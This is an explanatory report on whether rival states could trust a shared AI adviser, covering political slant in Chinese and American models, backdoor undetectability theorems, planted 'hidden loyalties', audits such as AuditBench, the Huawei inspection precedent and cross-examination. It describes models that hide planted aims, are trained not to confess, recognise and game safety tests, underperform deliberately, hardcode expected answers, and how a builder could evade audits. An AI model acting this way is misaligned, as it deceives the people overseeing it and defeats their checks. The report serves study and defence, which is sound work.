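Chinese law requires some political bias. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

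The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals. They also tested models from 2023 and 2025, and censorship has since become less obvious. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse political questions. They more often endorse the official position, though some are openly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence. An official slant in a fluent answer is harder for a diplomat to notice than a refusal, which makes it clear that something is missing.

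The slant can also affect answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics such as human rights and ethnic minorities elsewhere. DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. In an Estonian test described in Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek gave a vague answer to a question about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, and added that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue.

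In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports such narratives in 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, against 2 to 3% for the American models. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 assessed capability and other matters, but not political slant.

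China would have good reason to reject this kind of test as a measure of neutrality. It counts agreement with Chinese talking points, so a model that repeated every American one could still get a perfect score. The Commerce Secretary introduced the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". China's internet regulator also tests models, but for the opposite quality. According to an account quoted by Pan and Xu, its audits focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. An answer about Taiwan could easily pass one government's test and fail the other's. Rival states would therefore have to agree on the questions and the scoring before a result could reassure them both.

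### The language of the question

Two delegations sharing an AI would probably each use their own language, and the language can change the answers. In a blind comparison by Waight and colleagues, human raters found a commercial model's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the national language were more pro-government where the press was less free. Ozerov found the same difference between Chinese and English in most current models, including American ones, but it was much larger in Chinese models.

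The effect of language is less regular in judgments about incidents between states. Five of Bladon and Bent's seven chat models became more favourable to China when the scenario was in Chinese, but Qwen became less favourable, with its score falling from +2.91 to +1.92. The overall pattern was no clearer than in the base models. Mistral's French-made model favoured France only when the scenario was in French.

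A model's bias may also depend on where it is told it is running. When Ozerov told models that they were running inside a company in mainland China, some gave answers more favourable to China than when they were told the company was in the United States. A test in an American laboratory could therefore understate the bias an official in Beijing would encounter, or the other way round.

Suppose an American delegation asks a shared AI in English who provoked a collision at sea, and a Chinese delegation asks it the same question in Chinese. If each gets an account closer to its own government's view, both will find the AI fair and the other side unreasonable. The delegations could guard against this by asking every important question in both languages and showing both answers to both sides.

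### Removing a lean

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be neutral, but this only partly works. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its score fell from +3.09 to +1.37. That lowered the odds from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which is still a strong preference. A similar instruction from Salnikov and colleagues had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, which chose the American viewpoint 83% of the time with the instruction and 81% without it.

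Instructions to take sides work far better. When Salnikov and colleagues told the same four models to answer as a Chinese patriot, each chose the Chinese viewpoint at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 19% to 95%. Whoever writes the standing instructions for a shared AI could therefore undo a careful balance with one sentence, so both states would need to see those instructions and approve any change.

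Further training changes a model more deeply, but reports differ on how well it removes national bias. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, which researchers had derived from it, said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, though the original lean still appeared at times.

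Retraining may well correct bias on the topics that developers know about and leave it untouched on others. It also creates a new reason for distrust, because if American engineers retrain a Chinese model to remove its bias, China has to ask what they replaced it with.

### What a low score can miss

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, they reasoned much more often about which response the test expected, and some results changed substantially. Until recently, Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that they came close to American levels within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic documents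 and the same software that diplomats would use, but they can't be sure that a capable model hasn't noticed the test.

Even perfectly realistic tests would be poor at finding a hidden loyalty, because they average over many ordinary questions and a planted loyalty may act only on a secret trigger. If the trigger appeared by chance in one question out of a million, a test with as many questions as *PowerBench* had responses would miss it about 61% of the time. Even if the trigger did appear, a single odd answer among half a million would barely change the average. A builder could also choose a trigger that never occurs by chance. Bladon and Bent have published their scenarios, so a disloyal builder could even train its model to score zero on them.

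## Hidden loyalties and what open weights reveal

Unlike ordinary bias, a hidden loyalty is planted by someone who can anticipate how inspectors will test the model and keep the loyalty from showing in those tests. As far as anyone knows, nobody designed Qwen's preference for China in the shoot-down scenarios to escape notice, so swapping the countries' names was enough to reveal it.

For this reason *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, below backdoors and loyalties that need no fixed trigger. An AI adviser with a backdoor might give sound advice for years and change its answers only when a certain phrase appeared in a diplomatic cable. An adviser whose loyalty had no fixed trigger would have to recognise for itself which negotiations mattered to its maker's government.

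In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behavior, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician to ask about did not detect the loyalty.

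Even the state that built a shared AI has some reason to doubt it, because an honest maker may not know that its model has a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator left text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules.

### Why a clean inspection proves little

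Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that commercial operating systems already pose this problem. If Windows contained backdoors for the CIA, Russia or China could buy a copy and search it, and finding even one would justify refusing all American software. But their agencies can't find every exploitable flaw in so large a product, so a failed search doesn't show that Windows has no backdoors. Shulman thought the same was probably true of AI models.

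How far a clean inspection should reassure a state depends on how likely the inspection was to find a loyalty if there was one. Take a state that is 80% confident in a treaty verifier and needs to be 90% confident, as in the earlier example. Let q be the chance that the inspection catches a loyalty that is present, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the state's confidence is

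0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − q))

If q is 0.9, the state's confidence rises to about 0.98 and it can rely on the system. If q is 0.5, confidence rises to 0.89, just short of the threshold. A maker who knows how the inspectors work can design the loyalty to evade them, which pushes q towards zero and leaves confidence at 0.8 however many tests the model passes. Tests that the maker can't predict are therefore much more useful than published ones.

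### The 2022 theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical inspection. The theorem is about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. A system that distinguishes bombers from other aircraft in satellite images is also a classifier.

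In the formal definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h. A dishonest builder instead produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. With the key, the builder can take any input x and find a nearly identical input x′ that h′ puts in the opposite category. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h′ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

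The proof has two parts, for inspectors with different access. The first covers inspectors who can only send inputs and read the outputs, as an AI company's customers do. If secure digital signatures exist, a builder can give any classifier a backdoor that these inspectors can't detect. (A digital signature is a mark that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce.) Without the key, an inspector can't find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. A state that can reach its rival's classifier only through the rival's servers therefore can't rule out a backdoor, however many inputs it tries.

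Other inspectors can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that tampering can be undetectable to these inspectors only for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights start as random numbers. The builder follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a clique, or fully connected group of points, hidden in a random network of points.

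This second part doesn't extend to the models that governments would use. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which provides a clear standard for what a network without a backdoor looks like. A pretrained model has no such standard. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 work left open whether undetectable backdoors are possible in general once inspectors can see the weights.

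*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) narrowed the gap with a proof for networks of many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Every such network has pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. If the network was built honestly, nobody can find these pairs in polynomial time, but a dishonest builder can choose the matrix so that it knows how to make them. The weights look almost exactly like honestly chosen ones, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If a verifier used such a network to compare satellite images from different months, a builder who could alter the image files could make one particular large change that would barely affect the output.

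Bogdanov and colleagues also found a weakness in the lattice version of the 2022 backdoor. An outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as good as the builder's. They describe other research that does apply to language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use, and it requires even honest models to contain scrambled code. So nobody has proved that a practical backdoor in a large language model with public weights can escape every inspection, and no known method would reliably find one.

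### Whether the discoveries of 2026 weaken the theorem

The theorem is only as strong as its assumptions about which problems are hard, and AI systems overturned several beliefs of that kind in 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, the new algorithm takes roughly

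2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. For a million variables, the exponent is about 970,000 instead of 1,000,000, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O. The backdoor proofs assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so the refutation does not affect them. The refutation also removed a reason for thinking that finding cliques takes exponential time in the worst case, but the 2022 proof assumes only that finding a hidden clique in a random network takes more than polynomial time.

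*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the refutation to speed up attacks on some lattice problems in theory, but expressly does not claim a practical attack. ChatGPT wrote the derivation at the prompting of the cryptographer Nigel Smart.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, distinguishes lattices with extra algebraic structure from those without it. Anthropic's findings of November 2026 include a much faster quantum attack on some structured lattices, though at the sizes in current standards it needs vastly more computation than older attacks. For unstructured lattices, Anthropic found no better attack, and some of its results strengthened the case that they are secure. The 2022 backdoor relies on unstructured lattices, so its main assumption is now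 slightly better supported.

A cryptographic construction can contain mistakes even when the assumption behind it is sound, and AI has become good at finding them. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks and kept those that passed exact checks. Eight published constructions failed, including a voting protocol in which a coerced voter could no longer hide their vote. In every case the construction was at fault and the underlying assumption held. A state that hid a cryptographic backdoor in a model would have to worry that its rival's AI could find a similar mistake in the backdoor's construction.

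*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls only the labels in the training data can't plant a backdoor trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. The labels mark some examples as triggers, and the model must learn the trigger from those examples. A defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn it too. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. This is of limited help to a suspicious state, because it would need examples of the trigger and the maker won't supply them. A maker also controls the random numbers and the weights themselves, which the proof doesn't cover.

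### What a rival gains from open weights

A state that has the weights can run the model on its own computers, so its questions don't leave the country and the maker can't quietly replace the model or switch it off. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that American models carry the risk of being switched off because Washington now uses export controls to decide which models are open to the public and which are limited to approved users, a power he calls an effective "kill switch". Two states that each hold the weights can also compare a short digital fingerprint of them to confirm that they have the same model.

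Holding the weights also makes inspections harder for the maker to foresee. The state can ask millions of questions without the maker seeing any of them, and can examine the model's internal activity as it answers. Both raise q in the formula above. But each state can also test thousands of versions of a proposal on its own copy to find the wording that best sways the mediator.

A state with the weights can retrain the model to try to erase anything hidden in it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can fail, because a builder can make the signature-based backdoor survive further training. A state can also add random noise to each input to disrupt a trigger, but they found that a builder who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it. Once one state has altered its copy, the two states no longer share the same AI unless the other accepts the changes.

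The weights don't include the training data or any record of what the makers intended, and nobody can work out a model's purpose by inspecting the numbers. The weights may also be unavailable for the models that matter most. Chinese companies have usually published theirs, but MacCarthy reported in July 2026 that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed.

### Full disclosure and retraining from scratch

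In a stronger form of openness that Wiblin suggested to Shulman, the maker hands over all the training data and a record of every reward used in training. The rival checks this material for anything suspicious, retrains the model from scratch and confirms that it gets the same weights. Programmers do something similar when they compile published source code to see whether it produces the program they were given.

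The states' agreement must cover the random numbers, since the 2022 theorem shows that a builder can hide a backdoor in them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a known remedy, a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple version, each state picks a random number and sends the other a sealed commitment to it. Both then open their commitments and add the numbers together. As long as at least one state picked its number at random, neither can control the sum.

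Shulman replied that Wiblin was too optimistic. People have deliberately put vulnerabilities into open-source projects, where anyone can read the code, and he thought even a record of every change and every team meeting might not be enough. Retraining has the same limitation, because matching weights prove only that the maker described the process truthfully. If the data contains a planted loyalty, the rival's copy will have it too.

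Shulman still thought that disclosure "certainly helps", because each extra record is another place where a dishonest maker could slip up. The experiment by Lamerton and Roger supports this. Another AI that read samples of the training conversations could pick out planted ones even in the most diluted mixture, where they were about 3% of the data, though it made more errors than before. But those conversations openly encouraged violence, and a slight tilt in advice on fishing rights would be much harder to spot. Planted text can also be far rarer. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. A state searching billions of documents for a few hundred would need to know roughly what to look for.

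Disclosure is also a major sacrifice for the maker, because it gives the rival the recipe as well as the model. The rival must then pay for a second training run. A leading state might disclose the recipe for a modest system that only counts launchers, but it has little reason to do so for its best adviser.

### Proofs for the software, but not for the weights

Shulman's comparison with Windows is out of date in one respect. AI now finds many software flaws, and it can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis included such a proof, written in the language Lean. The same technique can prove that software does exactly what its specification requires. The program that runs a model is also much smaller than Windows, and a state that has the weights can write its own instead of using the maker's.

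The weights are harder to verify because a proof needs an exact statement to prove, such as "this program never sends data over the network". Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a model never to favour China in any conversation. Better AI inspectors will probably catch more of the carelessly made backdoors. But where the undetectability theorems apply, no efficient method, even one invented by an AI, can detect a backdoor without also solving the underlying mathematical problem.

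### How governments and companies treat rivals' models

Governments have mostly dealt with this uncertainty by keeping rivals' models out. MacCarthy reports that the US Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems, and that some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices. The State Department has told its embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. China has approved no American model for domestic use, and American companies officially refuse Chinese users. Chinese researchers and company experts have still used American models through servers abroad, which the Chinese authorities tolerated. More recently, the authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they said allowed US surveillance.

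American companies have been much less cautious. Airbnb reportedly uses Qwen for customer service, and MacCarthy names the search company Perplexity, the delivery company DoorDash and the legal firm Harvey among other users of Chinese models. By one analyst's count, Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

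These choices fit the threshold for reliance. A disloyal customer service model could do Airbnb only limited harm before the company replaced it, while a defence ministry could lose far more. For many of these companies, using Chinese models would make sense even if they had doubts about hidden loyalties, so their choices are weak evidence that the models have none.

Instead of bans, MacCarthy proposes common safety tests before release. A neutral body would set the standards, and authorised auditors would apply them to both American and Chinese models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model could pass all three and still favour its maker in a negotiation, so a shared AI would also need to be tested for loyalty.

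## Mutual audits and interpretability as evidence

In a mutual audit, each rival's own experts test an AI system with agreed access. Neither government has to take an outside body's word, as it would with the shared safety tests that MacCarthy proposes. The two states would have to agree on who chooses the tests, how much of the model the inspectors may see, who receives the findings, and how to show that the model in use is the one the inspectors examined. Audits of telephone equipment are a close precedent.

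### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The British government worried that phone and internet companies' reliance on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei put critical infrastructure at risk. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British officials had to judge the building secure, and Huawei's headquarters had to judge it fit to hold the company's source code.

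Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on which products the inspectors examined. A contractual matter limited that choice in 2020, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* said that nothing should constrain it. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters had not interfered. The inspectors sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the full details while British networks protected themselves. The board's *Annual Report 2020* says they did this in 2019.

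In 2018 the inspectors completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* shows that, after eight years, they still could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Before a computer can run source code, another program has to translate it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Inspectors who repeat the translation should get an equivalent file. Huawei's process was too disorderly for this because some of its tools gave different results on different runs and its machines held leftovers from earlier work. Huawei had produced a repeatable version of one product, but no British company could install it. By the end of 2019 the inspectors had matched eight product versions, though the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep this up.

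The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* described the risks to national security as "sufficiently mitigated". In its *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board could offer "only limited assurance", and it repeated this in 2019 and 2020.

The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The code alone could hardly settle that question, because a deliberate flaw would look much like the several hundred accidental ones around it. Each side could also cite findings that suited it. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted the NCSC's view on state interference and correctly described the level of assurance as essentially the same as in 2018, though it had already been "limited" then.

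An audit between the United States and China would be harder. Britain could stop buying from Huawei, which gave the company a strong reason to cooperate. A state with a large lead in AI may not need to sell to its rival. Inspectors might also keep a discovery to themselves. If Chinese inspectors found a phrase that made an American-built mediator reveal what the American delegation had told it, Beijing could gain more by using the phrase than by reporting it. Joint teams would make such a discovery harder to hide.

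Politics outside the centre also affected its work. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, which delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing tools. After Washington tightened its rules in 2020, the NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance for some products and advised phone companies to stop buying them. The British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. If two rival states shared an AI, the country imposing such controls could be one of the two that depended on the audit.

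### Showing that the audited model is the one in use

Matching is easier for AI in one respect, because a model's weights don't need translating. Two states that both hold the weights can compare fingerprints of the files. But if the model runs on the maker's servers, the rival sees only the answers, and the maker could switch to a different model for one important question. The filters, search tools and standing instructions also have to match.

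*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check which model produced an answer. Chips could keep a protected log of what they run, or devices that both states have vetted could record the data passing between chips. The states could also re-run a sample of the work on a small group of computers that both guard, and check whether the answers match. A mismatch would not always mean cheating, because identical runs can give slightly different results unless engineers prevent it.

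Sampling works well against a maker that cheats often. If the states re-ran a random 1% of answers, they would have a 63% chance of catching a maker that had substituted another model 100 times. If the maker had done so only once, at the height of a crisis, the chance would be 1%. Re-running every answer that mattered would be safer.

Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people are in on a deception and how well those people can lie.

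### Reading a model's internal activity

Inspectors can learn some things about a model by questioning it. If they hold the weights, they can also study its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Interpretability covers methods for using this activity to work out what a model represents and computes.

The simplest method is a probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity on examples they have already labeled, such as honest and dishonest replies, and train a small program to tell the two apart. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a probe can indicate whether a model has a hidden aim but not what the aim is. The paper's own method is to train the model to report its aims, which doesn't require access to internal activity.

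A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to ideas a person can name. If a feature for Russian interests became active while an AI adviser was discussing grain prices, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to describe the first one's activity in plain words. Steering changes the activity. To push a model towards honesty, researchers measure how its activity differs between honest and dishonest replies, then add that difference while it is answering.

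Inspectors can also compare a model before and after further training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which an AI agent inferred the subject of a model's extra training much more accurately from differences in internal activity than from questioning the model. An audit agreement should therefore give inspectors the base model and other earlier versions as well as the finished one.

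### Blind searches for a planted aim

To test these methods, researchers plant an aim in a model and ask others to find it without being told what it is. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model's hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. In another game that year, participants could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming from the models' answers alone.

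Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, replaced the human teams with an AI auditor so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

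| What the auditor could do besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model continue raw text, with many automatically generated prompts | Control over the format of the input | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | Control over the format of the input | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's reply, with generated prompts | Control over the start of the reply | 51.6% |
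| Nothing more | Chat | 35.5% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read a model's internal activity, though they need more access than a public chat window usually gives. One planted behaviour was similar to a loyalty that depends on the user's nationality. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the interpretability tools helped to find this behaviour. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

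Interpretability tools did better on a model that was sceptical about regulating AI. The auditor found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded 51.3% of the time, on average across the tools, on models trained with documents describing their behaviour and with the milder training against confession. On models trained with example conversations and a method that directly penalised confessions, it succeeded only 22.2% of the time and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a developer with a loyalty to hide would choose this second kind of training.

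We can use these rates as values of q, the chance of catching a loyalty, in the earlier example of a state that is 80% confident and needs to be 90% confident. With q at 0.58, the rate of the best tool, a clean result raises the state's confidence to just over 0.90. With q at 0.222, confidence rises only to 0.84, and the state should still decline.

A government could probably do better, since Haiku was a small model with a fixed budget and newer auditors are much more capable. But the planted behaviours came from brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty spread through a model's whole training. They were also broader than the loyalty to one politician that Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed to detect.

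Every model in the experiment had a hidden fault, so the results don't show how often an auditor would accuse a sound one. False alarms do happen, since models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Suppose an audit catches 58% of disloyal models and wrongly accuses 20% of sound ones. If a state was 80% confident that a model was sound before the audit, an accusation would have only a 42% chance of being right.

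Even a real defect can be accidental. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their own models sometimes ended an answer with an invented reply from the user, and traced the problem to a mistake in the training data. A rival state's inspectors, without access to that data, could have mistaken the defect for sabotage.

### Tests that a model recognises

Chow reported that both American and Chinese models recognised tests, and such models could behave well until an audit was over. Steering may help here too, and researchers have tried using it to make these models act during tests as they would in ordinary use. A state could also hide test questions among the real ones its diplomats ask, and keep doing so after the system enters service. A disloyal model would then have to behave well almost all the time or risk exposure. It could still wait for a real crisis, which inspectors would struggle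 to imitate.

Interpretability has a similar weakness, because a model's internal activity depends on what it is processing. Several of the tools in *AuditBench* used activity from just 50 general prompts. A loyalty that concerns a single strait may not show up in that activity unless a prompt mentions the strait.

Inspectors may also fail to understand a trace they have found. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into the program. The autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound, even where the undetectability theorems don't apply.

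### When the maker has the stronger AI

A leading state could keep its model's weights secret and still let a rival's inspectors audit the model. It would run the model on its own machines and let the inspectors control the format of the input and the start of each reply, which was all the best tools in *AuditBench* required. But the state would see every question, and the inspectors would need some way to confirm which model was answering.

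In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed that the weaker state use its own models to cross-examine the stronger one. This relies on arguments often being easier to check than to find. In the extreme case, a small program can verify a formal proof that only a very advanced AI could have written. Diplomatic advice can rarely be proved, so Shulman would add rules that make a lie hard to sustain.

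Suppose an American model advises both states that a proposed limit on undersea sensors would leave China's submarines no easier to find. Using a weaker model of its own, China could request the calculation and check each step, put the same question to several copies of the American model that cannot communicate, or ask again with the two countries' positions reversed. It could also require the American model to commit to its data and method in advance, much as scientists register a hypothesis before an experiment. Shulman noted that only about half of the results in leading journals may hold up when repeated, but that studies accepted based on a registered plan have done much better.

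The rules need testing. Shulman proposed training a strong model to deceive a weaker judge while obeying the rules. If the model keeps failing, and an honest model still gets its answers accepted, the rules work. In an early experiment, the research group Redwood Research had GPT-4 write programs containing backdoors and tested procedures for getting correct programs without letting a backdoor through. The procedures were only partly effective.

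Selective truth is harder to catch than false statements. Shulman pointed out that a journalist can mislead readers using only true statements, and an AI adviser could do the same. One check is to ask people who have read the advice factual questions with known answers. If the advice leaves them with false beliefs, it is misleading, even if every sentence is accurate.

The auditor in *AuditBench* was more capable than the models it examined, yet it missed most of the best-hidden behaviours. A weaker state's auditor would also be less capable than the system it examined. But cross-examination is easier than auditing, because it tests a particular claim instead of searching for an unknown aim. It works better for an AI that verifies treaties, whose claims concern objects that satellites can photograph, than for one that predicts what a foreign leader will do. Shulman expected cross-examination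 to close only part of the gap, perhaps on some critical questions.

### Evidence for both capitals

The origin of the tools matters as much as their success rate. Anthropic's researchers helped write *AuditBench*, and its auditor was an Anthropic model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, a program that the private company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Those writers regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing would probably view a clean audit from Anthropic the same way, and Washington would have similar doubts about Chinese tools.

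Publishing the tools helps because each state can then rebuild them and check that they work. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, auditor and code, including versions based on Alibaba's Qwen 3. The two states could also test each other's inspectors. Each would plant loyalties of its own design in some copies of a small model, leave other copies unaltered, and give them all to the other state's inspectors to sort. Both governments could then measure the rates of detection and false alarms. Each state would probably hold back its best methods of concealment, so the measured detection rate would be higher than the rate in a real inspection.

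Surprise tests catch more problems than announced ones, but a maker whose model fails one may suspect that its rival invented the standard afterwards. To prevent this, the inspectors could deposit their questions and scoring rules under seal before they receive the model, and unseal them when they release the results.

Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the two countries could share approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, even though binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the risks without having to trust its intentions. Such exchanges would let the experts who might later run a mutual audit judge one another's competence, though they wouldn't show that any model is loyal.

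Patell and Guest warn that a signal of good intentions can lose its value when a state's leaders change or its power grows. An audit can lose its value too, because it covers only one version of a model. The NCSC aimed to have every relevant Huawei product examined at least once every two years, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. A shared AI would need a new audit after each update, and both governments would have to keep using the old version until both sides' inspectors had finished.

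## Two separately built AIs instead of one

Rival states could avoid much of this auditing if each built its own AI by a published method. They would ask both systems the same question and compare the answers. Neither government would have to search its rival's weights for a hidden loyalty, because it would never rely on its rival's system alone.

### The argument from fossils

Shulman made the case for building separate AIs in his interview with 80,000 Hours, using left and right in domestic politics as his example. Each side's computer scientists train a model to predict events as accurately as possible. They then use interpretability to find what the model treats as true when it predicts, and take that as their answer. Shulman expects everyone who follows the method honestly to get the same answer, whatever their party, country or religion. He compares this to geology, where scientists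 of every faith give the same age for the dinosaurs even though their religions have incompatible creation stories. People who can't follow the evidence themselves can still see that the scientists agree.

Agreement between the two AIs is most persuasive to a state when the answer is unwelcome to it. If a Chinese-built AI and an American-built AI both found that a Chinese ship had caused a collision, Beijing could hardly dismiss the finding as an American trick.

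The comparison with fossils is weaker than it looks, though. Geologists can date a rock by the decay of different elements, so a flaw in one method need not affect another. But AI developers mostly train their systems the same way on much of the same data, so two separately built AIs could share a flaw.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats a different company name as weak evidence that two models are independent, because developers train on overlapping public text, derive models from common bases and test them against the same benchmarks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, across 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their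 errors, even when they came from different companies.

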